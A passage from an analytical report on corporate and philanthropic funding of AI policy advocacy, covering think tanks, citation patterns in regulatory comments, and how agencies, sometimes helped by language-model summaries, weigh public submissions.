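Other groups gave similar answers. Allied for Startups, which gets money from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, denied that sponsors influence its positions and said that start-ups and large technology companies depend on each other. Google and Meta did not reply, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, which collects responses to two reports by nonprofits.

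The sums are smaller than the campaigners' language might suggest. The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels' most influential think tanks* (2025) summarises an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money, which found that American sources supplied at least €115 million of the roughly €350 million that Brussels think tanks received. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent just over €7 million on leading think tanks in 2023, which is about 2% of the total if the €350 million also covers a single year. The World Resources Institute, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council, all based in Washington, were among the biggest recipients of American money.

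The few think tanks that specialise in digital policy could depend heavily on technology funding even if the average across all think tanks is low. Eight of the nine at the workshops had such funding, which left only one to compare them with, and nobody scored what any of the nine said.

### A British institute and the copyright consultation

In its copyright consultation, the UK government set out four options. It could leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception from which right holders could opt out. It favoured the last, which would let developers train on publicly available works unless the right holder objected.

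The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, argued in *Rebooting copyright* that existing law was unclear for both creators and developers. Its press summary, *Outdated copyright laws won't support creative sector in age of AI*, urged the government to proceed with the copyright exception. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, objected that the government should be able to imagine more for Britain than becoming "an AI hub for Silicon Valley".

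The institute's best-known donor is Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, a company that sells computing capacity to AI developers. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, puts Ellison's funding commitments at $270 million and reports that the institute defended its independence in developing policy. Oracle would probably gain from any rule that made training models cheaper. But it isn't clear that Ellison ever took a position on British copyright law, so the institute can only be said to have backed something that suited its donor.

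The institute was also agreeing with the government, which had proposed the exception first. Organisations that want influence often endorse what ministers already intend to do, whoever funds them. The report also recommended measures that AI developers had less reason to want, including ways to tell human work from AI output and a new centre to oversee compensation for artists. The report was separate from the institute's consultation submission, so its recommendations may differ from what the institute told officials.

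### Five matches out of five

| Group | Funder | Position | What is known about the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI | For the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | OpenAI is the registered sponsor and reportedly the only funder |
| ACT | Apple | Against rules that favour alternative app stores | Half of a $13.5 million budget |
| ICLE | Amazon and Meta | Doubtful that the Digital Markets Act will work | Both companies report it; amounts unclear |
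| Center for Data Innovation | Supporters of ITIF, including Amazon and Meta | The AI Act will cost too much | Names, but no exact amounts |
| Tony Blair Institute | Larry Ellison | For a copyright exception | $270 million in commitments |

All five took positions that suited their funders. Even if they had been a random sample of all funded groups, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 48% to 100%.

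The cases that reporters cover are far from a random sample. Suppose exactly half of 100 funded groups side with their funder on some rule. Reporters write about ten of the 50 that agree, because the funding makes the agreement newsworthy, and about one of the 50 that don't. A reader who sees that ten of the 11 groups covered agree with their funders might conclude that 91% of all funded groups do, when the true figure is 50%.

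The coalition in the first row also differs from the other four organisations because, according to Zukas, OpenAI's own lawyers set it up. Its agreement with OpenAI is therefore unsurprising. The other four had staff and opinions of their own, so whether the money influenced their positions is an open question.

### The dispute over AI safety philanthropy

Critics make a similar charge against the donors who fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico article, reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article argued that this network was pushing extreme risks to the top of the agenda, which might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with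 ties to the network.

The fellowships may be a more direct channel than submissions, because a fellow inside an agency might read the comments that a think tank fellow helps to write. The Politico article is therefore evidence that one donor had access to government, but not that the donor's grantees file matching comments.

IFP's counts allow a rough check on whether safety concerns crowded out others in the AI Action Plan docket. Of the 4,784 recommendations IFP extracted, 605 concerned evidence of risks from AI, including tests by developers or outside auditors and more money for government testing. Infrastructure had 1,129, and talent and education had 662. Safety was a large topic but didn't dominate, at least in a consultation held by an administration that wanted to hear about growth. The counts don't include information on who funded the organisations, so they can't be used to work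 out how many of the 605 came from grantees of one foundation.

The claim that the network benefits AI companies is as hard to assess as Anthropic's motives for supporting tests. A group could ask for mandatory testing because it fears dangerous models, and the testing could still give a large lab an advantage over its rivals.

Defenders of safety philanthropy have some good arguments. Coefficient Giving is more open about its grants than ITIF's corporate supporters or Build American AI's donors are about their contributions. A foundation has no product whose sales depend on the outcome. People who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe would naturally fund others who share that belief and expect them to say so to the government.

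These arguments are a better defense against the charge of hidden commercial lobbying than against the charge of building a bloc. A researcher at a safety-funded think tank who concluded that the risks were exaggerated might worry about the next grant, just as a researcher at ICLE might worry about funding from Amazon. The donor's motives don't remove that pressure. Publishing a grant in a database also doesn't help an official who reads a comment that doesn't mention the grant.

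A bloc matters because its members' opinions are not independent. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of groups and ρ is the average correlation between their judgments, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Twenty groups are equivalent to about seven independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and to fewer than two if it is 0.5. Nobody has estimated the correlation for the grantees of any AI funder, whether a company or a foundation.

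Shared funding is only one reason groups' positions are correlated. Safety researchers also read the same papers, go to the same conferences and often hire from the same few programmes, and so do industry lobbyists. Twenty groups could agree closely without a common donor, and the formula would discount them as heavily as if they had one.

### Why grantees and funders agree

Selection, in which donors fund groups that already agree with them, easily explains most of these cases. ICLE's economic outlook made it sceptical of regulating technology companies, and safety think tanks often grew out of a community that was already worried about AI. Funding a group that already makes the donor's argument is cheaper and less risky than trying to change a hostile group's mind. SOMO's own account of the Brussels think tanks relies on selection.

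None of the five cases includes a think tank that changed its view on AI after receiving a grant. This is weaker evidence against the idea that funding changes think tanks' views than it seems, because AI policy is young and many of these organisations had no position on it before they received funding. A think tank that opened its AI programme with a technology company's grant has no earlier programme to compare it with. For such groups, whom they hire may matter more than any later pressure on what they write.

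Shared conviction can look just like selection, because in both cases the group believes what it says. They differ in what would happen if the funder left. If ITIF is right about itself, it would reach the same conclusions without its technology donors, though it might well publish fewer of them. That would fit the work of Bertrand and colleagues, who found much clearer evidence that corporate grants affect how often nonprofits comment than that they affect what nonprofits write. A researcher could test this by following groups that lose a large donor for reasons unrelated to policy, such as a bankruptcy or a death.

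Funding could also affect what think tanks leave out. The Quincy Institute, a Washington foreign policy think tank, lists self-censorship among its concerns about special-interest funding, along with "perspective filtering", in which funding affects which views get heard. Its examples concern foreign policy, but a think tank with technology donors could also censor itself on AI. Without endorsing a right to train on copyright works, it could avoid the subject by writing a sincere submission about export controls.

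It is hard to tell whether a group deliberately avoided a subject in a consultation like the AI Action Plan, where respondents chose their own topics. A fixed list of questions would help a little, because researchers could see who skipped a question on copyright. But with a list as long as NTIA's, a respondent might have skipped it only because they ran out of time.

The better test compares groups that take money from AI developers with groups that don't. Suppose 70% of digital rights groups without such money discuss copyright, but only 40% of those with it do. The gap could come from self-censorship, or from developers choosing to fund groups that had never worked on copyright, so the researcher would again have to check what each group covered before the grant. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. Cases from other industries, such as Save the Children and soda taxes, show that the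 worry is reasonable but not how common such silence is.

Clear cases of a group opposing its funder on AI are hard to find, partly because they attract less attention. ITIF says it has done so, and a think tank that takes money from both Anthropic and Meta can hardly avoid it, because the two companies disagree. A more public example involves Common Sense Media, which is a partner of OpenAI but not a known grantee. In October 2026, nine months after announcing the joint ballot measure, Common Sense urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT because its own tests had found flaws in the safeguards (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). A group whose payroll depended on OpenAI might have found it harder to criticize the company.

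A group probably has more to lose from annoying a donor that provides a larger share of its budget. ACT would lose half its income if Apple left. CDT gets about a quarter of its income from corporations, and if several companies share that quarter, losing one would do much less damage. If money buys agreement or silence, the effect should be strongest in groups that get most of their income from one funder. Testing this would require knowing how much each funder gives, which most technology-funded think tanks do not publish.

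## Who supplies the evidence cited in AI submissions?

Companies can influence a consultation through the information they supply as well as the groups they fund. Tran and colleagues studied comments to US federal agencies and found little support for some researchers' concern that AI developers could use their expertise to overwhelm regulators with technical material. In comments of the same length, companies cited less evidence than charities, universities, government bodies and trade associations. But a count of citations doesn't show who paid for the cited research.

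### Information capture

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) defines information capture as the excessive use of information, and of the costs it imposes on others, to gain control over a regulatory decision. American agencies have to consider every comment they receive, so a well-funded group can keep sending data, memos and technical objections until the agency's staff struggle to keep up. Smaller groups that lack the resources to read it all drop out, so the well-funded group can win without persuading them, and fewer people are left to challenge the remaining claims.

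Wagner calls the underlying problem "filter failure". The law gives participants almost no reason to select or shorten what they send, and several reasons to send more. Information capture can happen without officials sympathising with an industry or the industry intending it. Even an agency can cause it by burying its own decision in detail.

Wagner's main examples were pollution and chemicals rules, but AI is also a technical subject in which companies hold much of the data. The theory therefore suggests that AI companies would flood regulators with technical material that others can't match. They may do this less when responding to a request for information, because the agency generally doesn't have to answer the replies and a company therefore gains less by overloading the record.

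Scholars also disagree about whether public comments help or hinder capture. A book on regulatory capture from the Tobin Project, an American research organisation, describes the notice and comment period as one of the defences that prevent the worst forms of capture.

### How much each group cites

From 208 search results in the Federal Register, Tran and colleagues chose the 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Businesses submitted 709 of the 2,664 comments in the study.

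The researchers used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to find every citation, whether it was a link, a footnote or an entry in a reference list. To check the model, they marked the citations in 101 documents by hand. About 82% of the citing sentences that Gemini extracted were correct, and it found about 90% of those the researchers had marked. It was right about 80% of the time on both links and footnotes. If it had missed more footnotes than links, it would have undercounted universities, which probably use more footnotes than companies do.

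The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations by type, mostly with fixed rules, such as checking the ending of a web address. They used another language model, Claude Opus 5, for many of the difficult cases. Websites made up 54% of the citations, research articles 20%, government documents 19% and legal sources 6%.

Long comments have more room for citations, so a simple average would mostly reflect who writes at length. Tran and colleagues used a regression to compare comments of equal length:

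log(expected citations) = 1.389 + T + 1.261 × L + organisation + docket

T adjusts for the type of commenter and equals 0 for businesses. L is the logarithm of the comment's word count, minus the average. The last two terms allow for organisations that always cite a lot and for dockets that attract more citations. For a business comment of typical length, every term after the first is zero, and the expected number of citations is e^1.389, or about 4. For universities, T is 0.876, which multiplies the expected number by 2.4.

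| Type of commenter | Citations relative to businesses | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The top four types of submitter all cited significantly more than businesses but did not differ significantly from each other. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Civil society organisations cited every kind of source at two to three times the business rate. Businesses cited about 32 government documents, 17 research articles and 6 legal sources for every 100 websites.

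Comparing comments of equal length is a fair way to test how well each group supports its claims. It is less suited to testing information capture, because volume is central to Wagner's theory. In this model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a company that swamped an agency with very long, heavily referenced comments could look ordinary once the regression controls for length.

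Businesses did not dominate the supply of cited research, even before any adjustment for length. They sent 27% of the comments but cited only 748 research works, compared with 1,146 for universities and 1,302 for civil society organisations.

### Citing one's own work

Companies might still gain an advantage by citing mostly their own research. Tran and colleagues counted a self-citation whenever a commenter cited its own website or a paper with an author from its own organisation. More than half of the 779 commenters in this analysis cited themselves at least once, and businesses did not reliably differ from other commenters.

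The top 38 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%), or about 55 each, while the remaining 741 averaged just over two. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Some had more chances to cite themselves because they commented more often or at greater length, but organisations of the same type still differed widely in their self-citation after the researchers accounted for comment length and total citations.

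Tran and colleagues also found that preprints, papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. The raw share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society organisations, but the type of commenter made no significant difference once they allowed for comment length and repeated comments from the same organisation. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

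When businesses cited their own research, they mostly cited preprints, which had not been peer reviewed (75 of 117 self-citations, or 64%). The share was 49% for civil society organisations and 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this difference as a lead for further study. They also write that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but this contradicts their counts, in which businesses' own papers made up 16% of the research they cited, compared with 40% for universities.

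### What can be concluded from the counts

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments *alone* are a means to information capture. The word "alone" matters because Wagner's description of information capture also includes meetings, phone calls and appeals after a rule is final, none of which a docket of comments would fully record. The researchers also left out reports and papers that commenters attached to their submissions, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment and many of the extra files were duplicates.

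Citations are also a poor measure of what companies know. A lab that describes its own unpublished safety tests gives officials information that nobody else has, but it may cite nothing. If it links to a technical report on its own site, the report may count as a website rather than as research. The business category covers companies of all kinds, so its averages are weak evidence about frontier labs.

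Tran and colleagues also describe commenters' roles, using terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, while an "honest broker" uses it to widen the range of options. The researchers see businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite little and rely on websites, and civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cite many sources of all kinds.

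This is the weakest part of their argument, because a campaign group can cite forty varied sources in support of a single demand. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment supports. A study they mention, by Furnas and colleagues, shows why this matters. It found that congressional committees and think tanks on opposite sides of American politics cited largely different research, with only 5% of the cited papers drawing citations from both sides. Readers of either side's documents were therefore shown only part of the science.

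The data also don't show whether a commenter relied on a source, criticised it or mentioned it in passing, and they don't show whether any official read the source or changed a decision because of it.

### Do trade associations do the legal work?

Trade associations cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the rate of companies, and government documents at about 2.3 times, but research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies write from experience and informal sources, while their associations argue in the legal terms that agencies use.

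This would make economic sense because a legal objection to a rule usually helps every member of an association, so members can pay for it once through their dues. Each company, meanwhile, is best placed to describe its own products. If industry divides the work this way, companies' comments understate the evidence that industry as a whole gives officials.

But the researchers compared associations with companies as groups, without matching associations to their members. Associations may cite more law simply because they employ more lawyers. A better test would be whether a company cites less law on dockets where its association has also commented.

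The study's self-citation figures also exclude any case in which a trade association cited a paper by a member company, even though members help fund the association. Under this definition, associations cited their own research in only 7 of 443 cases.

### Evidence from the food and tobacco industries

Tran and colleagues expected companies to cite themselves more than others did because of research on food companies. In *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021) examined 26 submissions from food and soft drink associations to World Health Organization consultations. The associations made 114 factual claims about regulation, for example that taxes on sugary drinks don't work. They backed 56 of these claims with evidence the researchers could identify, from 39 sources.

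The food industry had funded 13 of the 39 sources and had other financial links to another 13. Only four of the 39 were independent, peer-reviewed research. The associations cited those four to support six claims, and according to Lauber and colleagues, all six misrepresented the source to some degree. For example, the International Council of Beverages Associations cited a study of a drinks tax in Berkeley, California, as showing that people consumed more calories after the tax. The council relied on what people reported drinking and left out the study's sales data, which showed that sales of sugary drinks fell by 9.6% and sales of water rose by 15.6%.

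This is a more serious problem than anything Tran and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Lauber and colleagues looked for any industry money behind a source, including research grants to university scientists. Tran and colleagues looked only for authors or websites belonging to the commenter. If a drinks association cited a professor whose work Coca-Cola had funded, only Lauber's method would flag the citation. AI companies could therefore be doing what the food associations did without it showing up in Tran's results.

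The food study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether charities also cite research that supports their position and quote it selectively. In *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014) also judged the quality of 74 pieces of evidence to be poor, but all of them came from tobacco companies' submissions to a British consultation on cigarette packaging.

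*Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) compared the evidence cited by supporters and opponents of limits on e-cigarette flavours, which the US Food and Drug Administration had asked about in its 2014 proposal to regulate e-cigarettes. Opponents were more likely than supporters to rely on sources that had conflicts of interest or no peer review. The study did not compare companies with charities, so its result is about positions more than types of organisation.

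*Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* (Hardie, McCool and Freeman, 2022) compared 21 industry submissions with 36 from health organisations in a New Zealand consultation. Peer-reviewed work made up 37% of the publications that industry cited and 64% of those that health organisations cited. Sources connected to the tobacco industry made up 15.5% and 4.3%, respectively. This fits the AI finding that companies cite less research, but it also shows that peer review does not filter out industry-funded work, since 11 of the 18 tobacco-connected sources that industry cited were peer-reviewed.

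The New Zealand researchers also examined how each side used its evidence, which Tran and colleagues did not do. Both sides cited the same three publications on vaping among young people. All three industry organisations that cited them, and four health organisations, used them to argue that few young people vaped or that vaping was reducing youth smoking. Another 14 health organisations used them to argue that youth vaping was high or that youth smoking was rising. A count of citations would not have shown this difference.

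### Industry money in the research itself

Even a charity or university with no company funding could pass corporate influence on to officials if companies affect which studies exist. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can do this by keeping damaging internal research secret, publishing only favourable results, limiting outsiders' access to data, and funding academics whose honest work already suits them. In the last case, companies select scientists in the same way that funders select think tanks.

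They also give an example of how the choice of method can matter. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, researchers at its owner, Meta, counted a result as significant if it passed a loose 10% threshold. A study of the 2020 US election that Meta collaborated on used a stricter method that corrects for running many tests. People who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers treated this as not significant, but it would have passed the 10% threshold. The correction is good practice, but an official who read both papers could form too favorable a view of the platform.

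Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue their case without measuring how common these practices are, and most of their technology examples concern social media. Some figures on funding are available for AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, industry funded about 10% of them. Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding.

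The tenth of papers with industry funding received about 22% of all the citations, calculated by multiplying each group's average citations by its number of papers. If commenters chose AI papers as researchers do, roughly a fifth of the conference papers they cited would have industry funding. The true figure could be higher, because the study identified funding from the papers' acknowledgements, which are sometimes incomplete. It could also be quite different today, since the data end in 2022 and companies now publish some of their most important work on their own websites.

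Industry funding does not make a paper wrong or even favourable to industry. One of the best-known company papers introduces PyTorch, a free programming tool from Meta, and nobody cites it to oppose a rule. Gnewuch and Ruas did not test whether industry-funded papers reach conclusions that suit their funders. For sugary drinks, Lauber and colleagues cite an analysis in which reviews by authors with conflicts of interest were five times as likely as other reviews to find no link between the drinks and weight gain, but we can't infer from this how often AI research is biased.

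*Examining the sources of evidence in e-cigarette policy recommendations* reports conflicts of interest in the research that public health bodies in four jurisdictions cited. Of that evidence, 12% had conflicts involving drug companies, 7% e-cigarette companies and 3% tobacco companies. Researchers could do the same for AI comments with the data that Tran and colleagues collected, which already include the affiliations of many cited authors. They would need to add funders and then compare the types of commenter. If charities cited as much industry-funded work as companies do, their longer reference lists would be less independent of industry than they look.

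Such a check works only if researchers disclose their ties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain about an influential 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The article argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to strong measures. According to Casper and colleagues, five of its seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks and Together.ai. Future AI rules might affect all of these companies.

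In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" besides their universities and that the article gave only their personal views. This answers part of the complaint, since readers now know that other ties exist, but they can't tell from the note which authors have them or with which companies.

The ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong, and most of its authors were not among the five. Casper and colleagues also disagree with its substance, because they think that demanding strong evidence first can delay the rules that would produce it. But citation checks can miss such ties. If Meta cited the article in a comment and the publication databases listed its authors only under their universities, Tran and colleagues' method would not record a self-citation.

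## How do officials weigh comments, and whose comments change rules?

US regulators say they value data and technical advice in comments, but researchers disagree about whose comments change rules. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than other groups, but later ones found a clear business advantage. The newest work suggests that agencies often discuss comments without acting on them, and that they revise many provisions nobody commented on. Of the researchers discussed here, only Bertrand and colleagues recorded who funded the commenters. The others' results help answer whether companies have more influence than charities, but not whether company-funded charities have more influence than independent ones.

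### Sorting and answering comments

An official who spent ten minutes on each of the 10,068 published replies about the AI Action Plan would need about 42 weeks of full-time work, so officials have to choose which to read closely. *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation* (Guridi, Cheyre and Yang, 2024) reports that policymakers use rules of thumb to pick out the comments that seem most substantive. Critics say this dismisses too many other comments and can bias the policy.

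Agencies commonly group comments by the point they make and answer each point once. Spangher and colleagues give an example from 2017, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) answered comments on the Renewable Fuel Standard. The standard requires some fuel companies to get renewable fuel into the national supply. Petitioners argued that the programme would work better if the EPA moved this duty further down the supply chain. The EPA replied that they had not demonstrated this. Other commenters favoured placing the duty on "position holders", the companies that own fuel at distribution terminals. The EPA answered that this fitted poorly with its legal authority, which covered "refineries, importers, or blenders".

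These replies address the arguments and identify the people who made them only as petitioners or commenters. A reader can't tell whether one refinery or fifty made a point, or whether the same company paid several of the groups that made it.

The EPA also advises commenters to be concise, give the section number of the provision they mean, supply technical data and suggest substitute wording. A trade association's lawyer does this as part of the job, while someone who lives next to a power plant may have a good objection but not know which section it concerns.

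Topazian, McGinty and Hearne surveyed 115 former EPA regulators for *Understanding the Factors That Impact Federal Rulemaking* (2024). According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the results, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The survey records what officials say about themselves, and few would admit to giving way to a powerful company. It also covers a single agency, whose rules often depend on measured quantities such as emissions, and officials drafting an AI strategy may want something different.

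If officials do prefer data, commenters who can afford to produce it in the right form have an advantage. Meyer, Boxer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health* that each regulatory agency has its own requirements for the studies it will use. Systematic reviews used by policymakers often keep only about 5% of the papers they find, because the rest fail to meet criteria that academics often don't know about. A company preparing for a particular rule can design its study to meet those criteria.

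Explicit threats seem to matter less than one might expect. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, cite Libgober and Rashin, who read and coded comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most only supplied information, while few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. But officials can tell that a large bank can afford to sue even when its comment makes no threat.

### Summaries written by language models

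Language models can reduce the time officials spend reading comments. In 2025 the Canadian government consulted the public on a new AI strategy and used AI to analyse the replies. According to Geist (2026), this took weeks, when such a job would typically take many months. The ministry, ISED, said that human reviewers "validated and refined" the analyses. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that the ministry also said it had used some of the AI's output, paraphrased or directly, in its summary report.

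The public could check only part of the government's analysis. Canada's AI minister had also formed a committee of 28 experts, who supplied 32 papers and reports, and the government used AI to analyse those too. It posted all the experts' documents, so anyone could compare them with the official summary, but it had not posted the public's survey responses when Geist wrote in February 2026.

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) checks the official summaries on two topics against 5,253 records from the consultation. It uses an embedding model, software that turns texts into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. Broadly, a submission is well covered if the summary contains something close to it by this measure.

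In the version Mahajan posted in April, both of Canada's official summaries represented participants worse than a random baseline did, by 9.1% on one topic and 8.0% on the other, and effectively excluded about one participant in six. In a later version, Mahajan compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length and found that the summaries had better average coverage, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The later results therefore do not support the claim that Canada's summaries were worse than random.

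In both versions, the summaries covered the same views badly. In the later one, low coverage was concentrated among submissions that criticised educational technology or expressed distrust of technology and its oversight. The summaries' length does not explain this. Mahajan built other summaries of the same length by extracting text from the submissions, and these improved coverage both on average and for the worst-covered submissions.

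People who distrust technology are presumably more likely to want strict rules for it. A summary that underplays their views could therefore make the public's views look closer to the AI industry's than they are, even if no company helped write it.

The April version also found that a submission's length, its style and how much it differed from the others each helped predict how well the summary represented it. If unusual submissions do fare worse, a company that persuades five groups to make the same argument would increase the number of letters officials receive and make the argument less likely to be left out of the summary. Nobody has tested this with funded groups.

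A summary can also hide who is speaking. "Several nonprofits opposed licensing" means something different if the nonprofits share a donor than if they are independent. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a tool that keeps more of this information and applied it to 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. Their language model had to quote a passage as evidence for each topic it identified in a submission. When the researchers checked the quotes, 99.1% matched the source text.

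Users of the tool can filter the quotes by type of organisation or by name and then open the full submission, but they can't filter by funder. The researchers also told the model to return nothing for passages made up of names, job titles or affiliations, so it would probably skip a group's list of donors. The tool is the researchers' own, and the Commission did not use it to write its report.

Guridi and colleagues interviewed seven politicians and thirteen public servants in Chile and Uruguay about using language software in consultations. The politicians wanted tools that would show voters that the process was fair and the technology modern, while the public servants wanted to get through the comments faster and satisfy their superiors. Neither group could say clearly who should deal with the consequences of a badly chosen tool.

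### Do businesses have more influence?

In an early, small study of business influence, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), Golden compared the comments on about ten proposed rules from three federal agencies with the changes the agencies made. She found no undue business influence, even though businesses sent most of the comments at two of the agencies. Agencies were more willing to change a rule when commenters agreed with one another.

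Nixon, Howard and DeWitt reached a similar conclusion in *With Friends Like These* (2002), a study of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Tran and colleagues describe both as early studies that found little evidence of disproportionate industry influence. But studies of so few rules or only one agency could easily miss a moderate industry advantage.

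*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Yackee and Yackee, covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. The researchers coded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule contained more or less regulation than the proposal. Final rules moved in the direction business commenters wanted, but other commenters had no such effect. The more businesses dominated the comments on a rule, the stronger their influence appeared to be.

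This measure records the direction of a change. If companies ask for a lighter rule and get a stricter one, the measure counts that as a loss for them, whereas a simple count of changes would not. But it reduces each rule to a single scale. Companies can want opposite things, as AI developers and publishers do on copyright, and a rule can become stricter for one industry and lighter for another.

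Later research examined alliances rather than single commenters. In *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (2012), Nelson and Yackee surveyed groups that had lobbied on federal rules and compared their answers with the rules. They found that both agreement among the groups and the size of the coalition mattered. According to Tran and colleagues, research by Yackee and others shows that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence.

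The best-known European work also suggests that coalitions matter. In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Klüver used text analysis to compare the positions of 2,696 interest groups with European policy on 56 issues. A group's success depended mainly on the combined strength of everyone on its side, including the information they supplied, their support among citizens and their economic power. Klüver counted groups as a coalition if they wanted the same outcome, even if they had never spoken to each other.

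These results give companies a motive for what Bertrand and colleagues call "comments facilitation", since a grant that brings in a sympathetic charity enlarges the coalition. But neither coalition study traced money between members, so the studies show only why the tactic might work.

Sending many comments doesn't seem to be enough to change a rule. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examines how agencies respond to mass comment campaigns, and Tran and colleagues cite it for the finding that such comments have little measurable influence on final rules. This may be because ten thousand copies of a letter contain no more technical information than one. A charity or company that pays for a campaign may also have other aims, such as recruiting members or getting press coverage.

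Agencies can resist detailed arguments too. *Response of the Environmental Protection Agency to Public Submissions* (Agri and Kleinberg, 2021) examines the EPA's replies to comments on its 2020 rollback of methane rules and concludes that reasonable arguments often left the agency unpersuaded. Which arguments count as reasonable is partly Agri and Kleinberg's own judgment. Still, an administration that has promised to repeal a rule has little reason to keep it because of a well-researched comment.

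### Comments that agencies discuss but don't follow

Agencies often name or describe comments when they explain a final rule. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Love examined how often such citations came with a real change by tracking changes to the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Fan and Yao report that roughly two-thirds of the citations came with no responsive change to that text.

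According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A large company is more likely to sue, so an agency has good reason to answer its comment carefully, even if it rejects the comment.

Love's result makes some evidence of business influence look weaker. Bertrand and colleagues measured how similar an agency's discussion of a final rule was to a company's comment, but Love's result suggests that much of this similarity may come from agencies discussing comments without changing the rule. It doesn't show that grants fail to change rules, because about a third of citations came with a change and Love's study does not cover grants.

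The one-third figure also covers only comments that agencies cited, so it isn't a success rate for comments in general. Uncited comments may have had even less effect, but if an agency adopted a suggestion without crediting anyone, the citation count would not include it.

### Following each obligation through a rule

A long rule can contain hundreds of obligations, and a commenter may care about only one. Fan and Yao therefore followed individual obligations, such as a deadline or a requirement to report emissions, from the EPA's proposed rules to its final ones. Their sample included 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, weighted toward those that drew a lot of attention, and 70,075 comments in a form they could analyse.

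The two researchers used software and a language model to find the obligations, and another language model to identify which comments addressed each one. To check the matching, both researchers judged 100 pairs of comments and obligations without seeing the model's answers, and their judgments agreed closely with those answers. They ended up with 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 of the rulemakings.

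| Obligations in the proposed rules | Number | Share the EPA revised |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more commenters addressed them | 168 | 69.0% |
| Fewer than five commenters, or none | 12,075 | 51.5% |
| At least one commenter opposed them | 212 | 62.3% |
| At least one commenter supported them | 312 | 68.3% |

The EPA revised the heavily discussed obligations more often, by 17.5 percentage points. Much of this gap may come from differences between rulemakings. A controversial rule could attract many comments but be heavily revised for another reason, such as a lawsuit.

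Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking and found that the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed obligations (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). An obligation that would otherwise have a 50% chance of revision would then have a chance of about 61%, or plausibly anywhere from 45% to 74%. The data are compatible with comments having a substantial effect or none.

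The researchers matched comments to only 684 obligations, or 5.6% of the total. The EPA revised about 6,300 obligations, so even if it had revised all 684, almost nine in ten of the revised obligations would have had no matching comment. Fan and Yao suggest that most revisions have other causes, such as White House review, legal deadlines, lawsuits and the agency's own reconsideration.

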